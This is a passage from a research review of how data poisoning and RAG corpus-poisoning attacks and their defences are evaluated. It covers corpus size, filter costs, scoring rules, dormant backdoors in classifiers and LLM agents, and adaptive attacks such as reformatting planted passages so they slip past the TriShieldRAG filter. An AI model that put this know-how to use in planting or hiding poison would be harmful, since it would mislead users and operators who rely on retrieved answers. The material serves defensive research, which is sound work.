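Here *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 500 poisoned examples, the strength is 0.25.

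The number of poisoned examples and the mixture therefore both matter. In the experiments, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones, and replacing the clean lists with general instruction data reduced the rate of German answers to 0%. The regression model is only a partial explanation because it can't account for cases where a very large amount of poison worked without clean data.

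A researcher who tested the 5,000 lists undiluted would find an ASR of zero and might dismiss the attack as harmless. Most of these experiments involved fine-tuning two small language models, so it isn't clear how common the effect is. But clean data doesn't reliably weaken poison, and a larger training set also had opposite effects on different image-classifier attacks tested by Schwarzschild and colleagues. To find out how a particular attack behaves, researchers need to vary the number of poisoned items and the amount of clean data separately.

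### What a filter costs the attacker

When an attack needs a certain number of poisoned documents, a filter raises the number that the attacker must plant. If *K* documents have to survive and the filter catches a share *d* of them, the attacker needs on average

$$N = \frac{K}{1-d}$$

The table applies this to an attack that needs 250 surviving documents. The last column uses the price of the fake vaccine articles, which was five dollars for 2,000.

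| Share the filter catches | Documents to plant | Cost of writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | $0.63 |
| 60% | 625 | $1.56 |
| 90% | 2,500 | $6.25 |
| 99% | 25,000 | $62.50 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | $625 |

If a filter catches 60% of poisoned documents, the attacker must plant 2.5 times as many, and if it catches 99%, 100 times as many. Writing that many is still easy, so the protection comes mostly from the difficulty of getting 25,000 documents into the training data unnoticed.

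A test with a fixed number of poisoned documents can hide how much protection a filter gives. Suppose researchers plant 250 documents and their filter catches 60%. Going by the results of Souly and colleagues, the remaining 100 are too few for the attack to work, so the filter appears to have stopped it. An attacker could make the attack work again by planting another 375, because 250 would then get past the filter. If the researchers had planted 50,000 documents instead, even a filter that caught 99% would have left 500, and they might have reported that it did nothing. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by increasing the number of poisoned documents in steps and reporting how many the attack needs with and without the filter.

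The formula gives an average, so an attacker who wants a 95% chance that at least 250 documents survive would need about 10% more documents. The formula also assumes that the filter catches each document independently, which is wrong if the documents share a cue from how they were constructed.

The same filter gives more protection against an attack that depends on the poisoned share of the training data. If an attack needed 0.1% of the training tokens, the attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison a model with 13 billion parameters. A filter that caught 60% of them would raise the number needed to nearly 390,000.

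### What a filter costs the operator

False alarms are easy to overlook in a small corpus. The full Natural Questions corpus has 2,681,468 passages, so a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would discard about 26,800 clean ones. In the main experiment in *ToxicRAG* (2026), an evaluation of an attack on RAG systems, the index held only the 115 to 127 clean passages associated with the 100 target questions. The same filter would discard about one of these.

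Most of what a filter removes from a large corpus may be harmless. Suppose an attacker plants 500 passages and the filter catches 99% of them, or 495. Almost everything the filter removes is poison if the index holds only 120 clean passages, but less than 2% is if the index holds the full corpus. Someone checking the removed passages by hand would then have to read about 55 for each poisoned one.

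A small corpus also gives an imprecise estimate of a filter's false-positive rate. If a filter flags none of 120 clean passages, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 2.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 66,000 passages in the full corpus.

How much these losses matter depends on which passages the filter removes. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that rejects any document containing nearly all of a question's important words. The rule blocked every poisoned document that had the full question copied into it, but it also worsened retrieval from clean documents. They measured this with nDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. The score fell from 0.465 to 0.440 on one small corpus, SciFact, and from 0.267 to 0.134 on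 another, NFCorpus. NFCorpus questions typically have only two usable words, so many genuine documents presumably contain both.

### Larger and richer collections

In a RAG system, planted passages compete with genuine ones for a place in the retriever's results, and a larger corpus contains more competitors. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measured this effect by planting one passage for each of 3,452 questions, then enlarging the corpus while keeping the planted passages the same.

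| Passages in the corpus | Share that is poison | Poison in the top ten | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

After the corpus grew 210 times larger, the retriever still ranked the poison in the top ten for most questions, though that share fell by 12 percentage points. The ASR fell further, by 18 points. Qian suggests that the additional genuine passages weaken the poison's influence on the answer even when the retriever fetches it. Another likely reason for the larger fall is that the language model normally read only the top five passages, while poison that slipped to sixth place still counted as in the top ten. The figures for the two largest corpora come from a sample of 1,500 questions, with a margin of error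 of 2 to 2.5 points.

A larger corpus can lower the ASR as much as some defences do. On the corpus of 361,000 passages, Qian added keyword matching to the retriever and a second model to re-rank its results, which together cut the ASR from 57.5% to 41.5%. With no defence, the ASR was also 41.5% on a corpus of 21 million passages. A defended system therefore has to be compared with an undefended one on a corpus of the same size.

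The content of the added passages matters more than their number. Zhang and colleagues created medium and large expansions of their datasets by adding texts that contain the correct answers to the targeted questions. The table shows the ASR without a defence for the black-box PoisonedRAG attack and a version of CorruptRAG, the single-passage attack.

| Attack | Dataset | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
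|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG | MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG | Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG | MS-MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

For most questions in the original Natural Questions dataset, the retriever finds only one passage with the correct answer, so there is little correct text to counter the poisoned passages. After the large expansion, the undefended system had an ASR of 3% against PoisonedRAG, lower than the 5% TrustRAG had achieved on the original dataset. The undefended system also answered more questions correctly (89% compared with 68%).

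Popular subjects would get more of this protection than obscure ones, so the original datasets may be a fair test for obscure questions and the expanded ones for popular questions. CorruptRAG's results also show that some attacks remain much more effective than others against the same competing documents. On the original MS-MARCO dataset, the two attacks' success rates were only 15 points apart. After the large expansion, CorruptRAG succeeded more than five times as often as the other attack.

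A sparse corpus can also make a defence such as majority voting look worse than it would on a subject with plenty of genuine sources.

### Subject matter

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, compared a corpus of 67,941 documents from a computer-security forum with one of 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The attacker plants two documents that have to appear together in the results when someone asks a particular question, such as how to get round a login system. To avoid detection, the pair also has to stay out of the results for most harmless questions.

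| Corpus | Both documents retrieved | Hidden from harmless questions | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security forum | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Wikipedia | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Wikipedia was easier to attack than the security forum if only retrieval counts, but harder if the attacker also has to stay hidden. Thornton's explanation is that words about attacks are common on a security forum, so planted documents blend in. Those words are rare on Wikipedia, so the retriever fetched the planted documents for almost any question that touched on security. The sample is tiny, with three attempts at each of three scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario mostly had the same result.

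The corpus may also change whether a defence works. Thornton tested hybrid retrieval, which ranks documents by matching keywords as well as by meaning. On the forum, the retriever fetched both documents in 19 of 50 attacks without hybrid retrieval and in none with it. On Wikipedia, the retriever fetched both in all 25 attacks, with or without hybrid retrieval. But the Wikipedia test used a sample of only 2,000 articles, so the difference could come from the subject, the size of the corpus or both.

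Corpus size also makes another result harder to interpret. An attack designed to satisfy both kinds of matching succeeded against hybrid retrieval in 20–44% of attempts, depending on the settings. Thornton ran it on 2,000 forum documents, whereas in the test on the full forum the planted pair had about 34 times as many documents to compete with. The attack shows that hybrid retrieval can fail, but its success rate on the full forum might be much lower.

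### One target at a time or all at once

Researchers who test many targets also have to decide whether to plant the poison for all of them at once. Sung and colleagues tried both approaches on SciFact, which has 5,183 documents and 300 questions, and NFCorpus, which has 3,633 documents and 323 questions. They wrote five poisoned documents for each question. Poison made up 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus when they attacked one question at a time, and 22% and 31% when they attacked every question at once.

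| Corpus | Retrieval quality, clean | One target at a time | All targets at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.465 | 0.183 | 0.138 |
| NFCorpus | 0.267 | 0.160 | 0.138 |

The scores are nDCG values for a hybrid retriever. Most of the damage occurred with only five poisoned documents in the corpus, because all five were written for the question being asked. The share of poison in the whole corpus is therefore a poor measure of the danger to a particular question.

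Planting the poison for every question at once did further damage because poison for one question also turned up in the results for others. With one of the retrievers on NFCorpus, the average number of poisoned documents in the top ten rose from 3.6 to 7.2. The share of questions that retrieved their own poison barely changed (82% and 81%), but the share that retrieved any poison rose from 82% to 97%. Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval, not how many answers would have been wrong.

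This interference would probably be slight in the full Natural Questions corpus, where one planted passage for each of 100 questions would make up only 0.004% of the corpus. In an index with 120 clean passages, the same 100 planted passages would make up about 45%. Filtering out unusual passages would be a very different task in the smaller index, because planted passages would be almost as common as clean ones.

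### Learning from smaller tests

A small corpus can exaggerate an attack, because the poison competes with few genuine passages. It can also make a defence look better than it is, because a filter has few clean passages to discard by mistake. When both happen in the same test, the reported fall in ASR is too large and the loss of clean passages looks too small. The German experiment shows that a small dataset can also hide an attack altogether.

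Researchers who can't afford full-scale training can still learn much by testing at several smaller sizes. If 250 poisoned documents work at 600 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, researchers have a reason to expect them to work at 13 billion that a result at one size would not give. They also don't always need to train from scratch. For the experiments on switching to German, Souly and colleagues resumed training a published model from a copy saved halfway through its training, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

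A failed attack on a small model is weak evidence that a large one is safe. Hu and colleagues also tested a trigger made of ordinary-looking file paths, using the same poisoned data for every model. The attack succeeded on 13% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. A team that could test only the smallest model would see a weak attack that left little for a defence to prevent. Repeated runs are as important here as larger models, because the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24% to 84%.

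Some measurements, such as a filter's false-positive rate, don't require any training. Researchers can estimate this rate by running the filter on clean passages drawn at random from the full corpus. With 100,000 passages and a true rate of 1%, the estimate would usually be within 0.06 percentage points of the true rate, or about 1,700 passages in the whole of Natural Questions.

For retrieval, researchers can measure the ASR on corpora of increasing size and extend the trend. In Qian's experiments, the ASR fell by 6.4 points between 100,000 and 1 million passages. Assuming the same loss for each further tenfold increase gives a predicted ASR of about 45% at 21 million passages, fairly close to the measured 41.5%. This trend applies to adding general Wikipedia passages. Adding correct answers to the targeted questions has a much larger effect, which researchers can test on a small corpus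 by adding a few genuine passages per question and measuring the ASR again.

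## What is counted as a successful attack

Every attack success rate (ASR) depends on a rule for deciding which answers count as successes. The usual rule for RAG systems is string matching, which counts an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen answer appears anywhere in the system's answer. *PoisonedRAG* uses it because a rule requiring the two answers to be identical would miss successes such as "The CEO of OpenAI is Tim Cook" when the attacker's chosen answer is "Tim Cook".

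Zou and colleagues checked the string-matching rule by reading answers themselves. For the black-box attack on Natural Questions, string matching and human readers gave ASRs within 5 percentage points of each other on all five language models they compared. But *PoisonedRAG* reports this check only for undefended systems, which mostly repeat the poisoned passages' claims. A defended system may discuss the attacker's claim in order to reject it, and string matching would count that as a successful attack.

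### Four answers to each question

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested how much this matters. They saved four answers to each question, one for each combination of clean or poisoned passages and defence off or on. The question, the attacker's target, the language model and its settings stayed the same across all four. They used the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B as the main language model and five retrieved passages per question.

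One of the defences was the paper's own adaptation of TrustRAG. The table shows how many of the 100 HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's target when the attacker could add one poisoned passage per question.

| Retrieved passages | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

Judging by the second row, the defence did nothing. But the 60 questions with the defence on were not the same 60 as with it off:

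| | Target in the defended answer | No target in the defended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target in the undefended answer | 40 | 20 (prevented) |
| No target in the undefended answer | 20 (introduced) | 20 |

Dahal and Xiong call the share of questions in the top right cell prevention and the share in the bottom left cell introduction. The difference between them is the net reduction, which equals the fall in the ASR. They also calculate the clean-target change, which is how much the defence raises the share of target answers when there is no poison. For this defence,

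$$\text{net reduction} = 20 - 20 = 0$$

$$\text{clean-target change} = 29 - 17 = 12$$

The 95% interval for the net reduction is −12 to 13 points, after allowing for groups of questions that share poison. With five poisoned passages per question, the same defence prevented 65 target answers and introduced one, so the count fell from 96 to 32. In another attack, a poisoned passage is meant to mislead only in combination with a genuine one. Against that attack, TrustRAG prevented 10 target answers and introduced 20 across 311 questions.

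Some evaluations cannot detect introductions. To save computation, *InceptionRAG* (2026) runs defences only on the attacks that succeeded without one, and calculates the share that still succeed. On the 100 HotpotQA questions, this method would cover 60 attacks, of which 40 would still succeed. The defence would appear to have stopped a third of the attacks, even though the total number of target answers had not changed.

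The clean row shows that a defence can reduce the number of extra target answers that poison causes without reducing the total under poison. Without the defence, poison raised the count by 43 (from 17 to 60), and with it by only 31 (from 29 to 60). The whole apparent improvement of 12 comes from the defence adding target answers to clean questions. Dahal and Xiong therefore advise against reporting this difference on its own.

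The clean answers also show how many successes can be attributed to the attack. Of the 60 undefended answers that contained the target, 14 were to questions whose clean answers also contained it. In 45 of the other 46 cases, the target disappeared when the researchers removed the poisoned passages and regenerated the answer.

### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

Dahal and Xiong then read the answers to all 40 questions on which the defence had changed the string-matching result. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions, meaning that the undefended answer endorsed the attacker's target and the defended one did not. They confirmed only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the target but questioned or rejected the poisoned evidence. String matching counts these answers as successful attacks, even though an operator would want a defence to produce them.

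They also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, judge whether each answer endorsed the target. They did not tell it which defence had produced the answer, and they allowed it to reply that it was uncertain. The next table compares the two scoring rules when each question has one poisoned passage. Besides TrustRAG, it covers KeywordAgg, which has the model answer from separate passages and then combines the results, and a prompt that tells the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

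| Dataset | Count out of 100 | No defence | KeywordAgg | Cautious prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Contains the target | 60 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| | Judged to endorse it | 35 | 34 | 61 | 11 |
| | Judge uncertain | 9 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Natural Questions | Contains the target | 64 | 42 | 70 | 46 |
| | Judged to endorse it | 42 | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| | Judge uncertain | 11 | 13 | 13 | 11 |

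On HotpotQA, TrustRAG has no effect when measured by string matching, but according to the judge it cuts endorsements from 35 to 11. On Natural Questions, the choice of rule changes which defence looks best. KeywordAgg is slightly ahead of TrustRAG by string matching but well behind it according to the judge. On both datasets, the cautious prompt made the system more likely to endorse the attacker's answer, and string matching understated the increase.

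The judge measured a fall of 24 on HotpotQA, while the manual check showed a net improvement of only 10. These results are compatible because the manual check left out the 40 questions where both answers contained the target. On some of those, the undefended answer probably endorsed the target, while the defended one mentioned and rejected it.

The two rules also give different counts for the undefended system, where string matching counted 60 successes and the judge 35. This gap is harder to explain, because string matching agreed closely with human readers in the original PoisonedRAG experiments. Those experiments planted five passages per question, so the model usually read only poisoned passages. With one poisoned passage and four genuine ones, the model may mention both answers more often. The judge may also have missed some endorsements.

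String matching can count a refusal as a success. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives the example of an attacker whose target answer is "no". The reply "I do not know" matches because "not" and "know" both contain those letters. The error is worst for defences that make a system decline to answer.

### When scoring misses the harm

A stricter rule avoids these errors but can miss attacks that work. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about British building regulations. The paper counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, left out the correct one and was not a refusal.

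In three case studies, He planted a fake notice saying that a 2026 amendment had changed a requirement. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said it had replaced the old one. A typical answer gave the correct minimum width for certain escape stairs, 800 mm, as the 2019 requirement, then said the amendment had raised it to 900 mm. Under the scoring rule, none of the 18 counted as a successful attack, because the correct value was still in the answer. The most worrying case lowered the required height of guarding at roof edges from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm. The automatic scoring marked all six answers correct, although a builder who followed them would have used the attacker's number.

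Checking whether an answer contains a value is therefore a poor way to test whether it tells the reader to use that value. For agents, the equivalent test is what the agent did, which researchers can often check directly.

Even a sensible rule gives the wrong result if researchers apply it to incomplete answers. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's code saved only the first line of each final answer from KeywordAgg. On HotpotQA, string matching found the target in 23 of these shortened answers with one poisoned passage and 26 with five. It found the target in 60 and 91 of the full answers. With five poisoned passages, the defence barely changed the ASR, but it would have seemed to cut it from 96% to 26% if the code had not been corrected.

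### How reliable the judge is

To check the judge, Dahal and Xiong labelled 100 answers themselves without knowing which model or defence had produced them. Five had no defined target, and the judge labelled 26 of the other 95 as uncertain. Its labels matched the human labels on 64 of the remaining 69. If uncertain labels count as disagreements, agreement falls to 67%. They deliberately included many difficult cases in the sample, so agreement on ordinary answers is probably higher.

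The size of TrustRAG's effect on HotpotQA depends heavily on how the uncertain answers are counted. If all of them endorsed the target, there would be 44 endorsements without a defence and 21 with TrustRAG. The reduction could be as small as 14, if only the defended system's uncertain answers were endorsements, or as large as 33, if only the undefended system's were. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG would have at most 18 endorsements and KeywordAgg at least 20, so TrustRAG does better by at least two. These ranges assume that the judge's definite labels are correct.

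*ToxicRAG* reports higher agreement. Three people labelled 300 attacks on undefended systems, and the judge matched the majority label on 285 of them. This judge had to answer yes or no and was also shown the system's answer from before the attack. The agreement may not hold for defended systems, whose answers tend to be longer and more qualified.

Research on jailbreaks provides stronger evidence of this problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models with human labels on 6,642 answers to harmful requests. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance when the attack, the attacked model or the subject changed. Those judges had to recognise harmful content, which is less clearly defined than a particular wrong answer, so judges of poisoning are probably more accurate. But researchers should check a judge's accuracy on answers from each defence they compare, and report how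 often it was uncertain.

The choice of rule does not always matter. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) scored its defences by string matching and by a judge, and the defences ranked in the same order under both. One would expect this when the defences do little to change how a system words its answers.

### Refusing to answer

A refusal lowers the ASR as much as a correct answer does. Experiments by He on building regulations show how misleading this can be. One of the defences was a filter that removed any passage whose source document was not on an approved list. Another checked each answer against the evidence it cited and withheld answers it could not confirm. The table gives results for 72 questions targeted by an attack, each asked three times, and for 78 questions with no poison.

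| Defence | ASR | Refused under attack | Correct under attack | Correct without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Approved-document filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Filter and answer check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |

The combination in the last row has the lowest ASR, but it refused to answer most questions, and under attack it gave fewer correct answers than the undefended system. Calculating accuracy only for the questions it answered would hide this problem, because 84% of those answers were correct, about the same as for the filter alone. The answer check withheld both true and false answers because it could not confirm them, and it never identified a contradiction in these runs.

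The useful comparison is the share of all questions the system answers correctly, with refusals counted as failures. Researchers need this figure for both poisoned and clean questions, because a defence that refuses only when it detects an attack is much less disruptive than one that refuses everybody. Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG's accuracy under attack was often more than 20% below that of an undefended system with no poison.

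A system's usefulness can be harder to score than an attack's success. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG on 200 further clean questions from each dataset, and the judge could not decide whether the answer was correct for 147 questions on HotpotQA and 139 on Natural Questions. Without the defence, it was undecided on 80 and 66. Comparing answers word for word with a short reference answer would not work either, because the typical TrustRAG answer was about 170 words long. Their experiments show that this version of TrustRAG made the system endorse the attacker's answer less often, but not how much it reduced the system's usefulness.

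A classifier usually can't refuse, but a defence can damage it so badly that the trigger stops working along with everything else. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) therefore require a minimum level of ordinary accuracy before they accept a low ASR as evidence that a defence worked. They also apply the same defence to a twin of each poisoned model, trained with the same recipe but almost no poison. Any accuracy the twin loses comes from the defence itself rather than from removing a backdoor.

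For one standard attack, seven of eight defences reduced the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth destroyed the model. Comparison with the twin can also reveal false benefits. Two published defences had seemed to improve the accuracy of some poisoned models, but they also improved the twins, because an unsuitable training schedule had left both less accurate than they could have been.

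### One threshold and two poison budgets

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system decline to answer when the retrieved passages look suspicious. One checks for an unusual gap between the passages' retrieval scores, which measure how well each passage matches the question. They set its threshold to flag about 1% of clean questions and used the same threshold for every attack.

The detector intercepted 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's target when each HotpotQA question had one poisoned passage, but none of the 96 when each had five. A single poisoned passage stands out from the four genuine ones beside it, but none stands out when all five retrieved passages are poisoned, because their scores are similar.

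A different threshold would not have solved this. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46, slightly worse than ranking at random. Even when the researchers allowed about 20% false alarms, none of their six detectors caught more than 4 of the 96. The same thing happened with a different language model, Mistral 7B. The detector intercepted 78 of 80 target answers when there was one poisoned passage, and none of 100 when there were five.

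TrustRAG has the opposite weakness under string matching:

| Poisoned passages per question | No defence | Score-gap detector | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 5 | 96 | 96 | 32 |

A team that planted one passage per question would conclude that the detector was nearly perfect and TrustRAG useless, while a team that planted five would conclude that the detector was the useless one. (By the judge's count, TrustRAG did well both times, with 11 and 9 endorsements.) In the original experiments on the defence, *TrustRAG* (2025) also reports a higher ASR at a lower poisoning rate with one language model, 11% at a rate of 20% compared with 1% at a rate of 100%. This is plausible because a lone poisoned passage has no others like it to cluster with.

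An attacker can choose how many passages to plant, so the result that matters for each defence is the one at the number of passages where it performs worst. The detector performs worst against five passages.

### A low rate and a removed backdoor

When an attacker poisons a model's training, a defence may stop the trigger from producing the attacker's chosen output without removing the backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only that output, so it can't show whether the defence removed the backdoor or just suppressed the output.

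Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, describe how a common defence for text classifiers can cause the trigger to produce a different wrong label. The defence trains the model to give the attacker's label a lower probability when the trigger is present. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the other labels become more likely, and the right label doesn't necessarily gain the most.

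Suppose a model sorts news into four equally common topics, and a backdoor makes it label any article with the trigger as sport. After a defence, it labels all those articles as business instead. The ASR, which counts only sport, has fallen from 100% to 0%, but the trigger still decides every label. A better measure is how often adding the trigger changes the model's prediction in any way:

$$\text{trigger effect} = \frac{\text{number of } x \in D \text{ with } f(T(x)) \neq f(x)}{\text{number of } x \in D}$$

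As before, *f* is the classifier and *T* adds the trigger. *D* contains test inputs from every class, including the attacker's target class, which the ASR leaves out. If the model otherwise labels every article correctly, the trigger effect in this example is 75% both before and after the defence. It would be close to zero if the defence had worked. Any added text can change a few predictions, so researchers also need to measure the trigger's effect on a model that was never poisoned.

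*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether a defender could displace an unknown backdoor by training a second, known one into the same agent. In 100 cases where the second backdoor took hold, the original disappeared in about 56 and remained detectable in about 44. In some of those 44, the original trigger almost never produced the original action but nearly always produced the second backdoor's action. An attack success rate based on the original action would be close to zero in those cases, although the agent still responded to the attacker's trigger.

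A backdoor can remain in a model even when its trigger no longer has any visible effect. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that image models whose ASR was close to zero after a defence still contained dormant backdoors. Riaz and Yu found that backdoors designed to have a low ASR escaped four detectors. A low ASR is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, whether someone measures it after a defence or on a model they have just downloaded.

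Researchers who claim that a defence has removed a backdoor need to measure how much of it remains in the model, separately from how often the original trigger works. They can compare the defended model's internal response to triggered inputs with the responses of the same model before the defence and of a never-poisoned model. If the backdoor is gone, the defended model should resemble the never-poisoned one. They should also test whether inputs other than the original trigger still produce the attacker's behaviour. An operator who only needs to block one known trigger does not need these extra tests, because the ASR and the trigger effect measure that directly.

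For a RAG system, the corresponding question is whether the language model can still read the poison anywhere. He's approved-document filter kept every poisoned passage out of the text given to the model, yet five of the 216 answers still counted as successful attacks. In two similar cases from a later run, He examined everything the model had been given and found the false claim in short descriptions that the system had generated from the poisoned documents when it first indexed them. The filter did not check these descriptions.

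## Attackers who know the defence

A sound scoring rule measures how often one attack works. Most of the tests so far used a static attack, meaning one that the researchers did not change in response to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it.

Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even when its enemies know how it works. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle for military ciphers in 1883. An enemy might obtain the design, so security should depend only on a key, which is easy to replace. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) apply a similar principle to poisoning. They accept that a real attacker may not know the defender's training procedure or clean data, but want defences that hold up against one who does.

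### Why the best attack matters

The case for testing adaptive attackers has three premises:

1. Attackers learn how deployed defences work.
2. They choose their poison after learning this.
3. They choose the most effective poison they can produce.

Therefore, the attack success rate (ASR) that matters to an operator is the highest one an attacker could achieve within a stated budget. The budget has to cover more than the number of poisoned items. It also includes what the attacker knows, how much computing power they have and how often they can probe the system. If *B* is the budget and 𝒜(*B*) is the set of attacks it allows, then

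$$\text{ASR}_{\text{worst}}(B) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{A}(B)} \text{ASR}(P)$$

The first premise, that attackers know the defence, is usually safe. Researchers publish their defences, often with the code, and operators install them. An operator can keep some details secret, such as a filter's threshold, which may slow attackers down. But an attacker who can add documents and then query the system may work out those details by trial and error, and the operator might never notice.

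Attackers can adapt their poison to a new filter if they are targeting a corpus that accepts new documents every day. But when a developer runs the same filter over an archive of old web pages, any poison there was written before the filter existed. Static tests are more relevant to that developer, although the poison in the archive may look nothing like the published kind.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because many attackers have little skill or no way to probe the system. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, show how much access can matter. They planted 50 documents in corpora of millions and counted a success when at least one appeared in the top 20 results for a question. With full access to a retriever called Contriever, they succeeded on 89% to 99.5% of questions, depending on the dataset. When they attacked any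 of the eight retrievers they tested with documents made for another, they succeeded on less than 1% of questions.

But some attacks, such as black-box PoisonedRAG, don't need that kind of access. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes Confundo, a method that trains a language model to write poisoned text that still works after a system has filtered, re-ranked or paraphrased it. If someone released such a model, attackers would also need little expertise.

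### TriShieldRAG before and after adaptation

Attackers needed almost no skill to adapt to TriShieldRAG, a defence with three layers. The first screens each document separately, the second ranks the retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, and the third has three language models answer the question and compares their answers. Mohanty and colleagues tested it on the full Natural Questions corpus of 2.68 million passages, with five planted passages for each of 100 questions.

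Almost all of the fall from 79% to 1% came from the first layer, which gives each document a suspicion score and blocks any that score 0.5 or more. All 500 published passages scored exactly 0.5 because of a single check on their format. If the layer had blocked only scores above 0.5, it would have let them all through.

The researchers then adapted the attack by reformatting the passages while keeping the false claims word for word. They did no optimisation and never accessed the retriever. The scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.31, so all 500 passages got past the first layer.

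| Dataset | Attack | ASR with no defence | ASR with TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Published | 79% | 1% |
| | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Published | 89% | 10% |
| | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

On the same adapted passages, TriShieldRAG gave no measurable protection on either dataset. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that it was harmful on Natural Questions, where there was a 6-point gap that did not appear on HotpotQA. The Natural Questions rates were steady across four runs, but every run used the same 100 questions, so a different set might not show the gap.

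However, the adapted passages do worse than the published ones against an undefended system. An attacker with both versions would use the published one against an undefended system and the adapted one against TriShieldRAG. Against that attacker, the defence lowers the ASR from 79% to 62% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 85% on HotpotQA. These falls of 17 and 4 points are much smaller than the 78 and 79 points measured with the published passages. On Natural Questions, the first layer alone would probably have done better than all three, since the adapted attack succeeded only 56% of the time without the later layers.

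An operator who expects mostly unskilled attackers could take a weighted average of the ASRs for attackers who adapt to the defence and those who copy the published passages. The ASR against TriShieldRAG on Natural Questions would be about 7% if one attacker in ten adapted and about 32% if half did. A larger share would probably adapt once the defence was widely used, because copying would no longer work.

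### Why the later layers failed together

Engineers add layers to a defence in the hope that the layers will fail independently. If three layers each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. TriShieldRAG's second and third layers don't fail independently, because both rely on the same retrieved passages.

The second layer gives each passage a trust score:

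$$\text{trust} = 0.45\,s + 0.35\,c + 0.20\,r$$

Here *s* is the reliability of the source, *c* is the passage's consistency with the other retrieved passages, and *r* is its relevance to the question. The layer drops any passage that scores below 0.35. It measures consistency by counting shared words, which is meant to give a false passage among true ones a low consistency score. But passages written to support the same false claim also share many words, so if there are enough of them, the genuine passage gets the low consistency score instead.

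In the third layer, models from Anthropic, Mistral and Meta read the remaining passages. If enough of their answers agree, the system accepts that answer. If not, it discards the least trusted third of the passages and queries the models once more. The same poison can mislead all the models because they read the same evidence, even though they come from different companies.

Mohanty and colleagues measured this by choosing how many of the five passages were poisoned, using the adapted attack on Natural Questions.

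| Poisoned passages out of five | ASR | Average agreement between models | Questions on which the third layer discarded a genuine passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when all five passages were poisoned and almost every answer was wrong. Their agreement therefore reflected how consistent the passages were, whether or not they were true.

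The last column shows that the third layer discarded genuine passages most often when there was no poison, and never when at least three of the five passages were poisoned. This doesn't fit one part of the researchers' explanation, that the extra harm on Natural Questions comes from the third layer discarding genuine passages once the second layer has ranked them below the poison. The shared evidence explains why the later layers gave no protection, but the cause of the extra 6 points is less clear.

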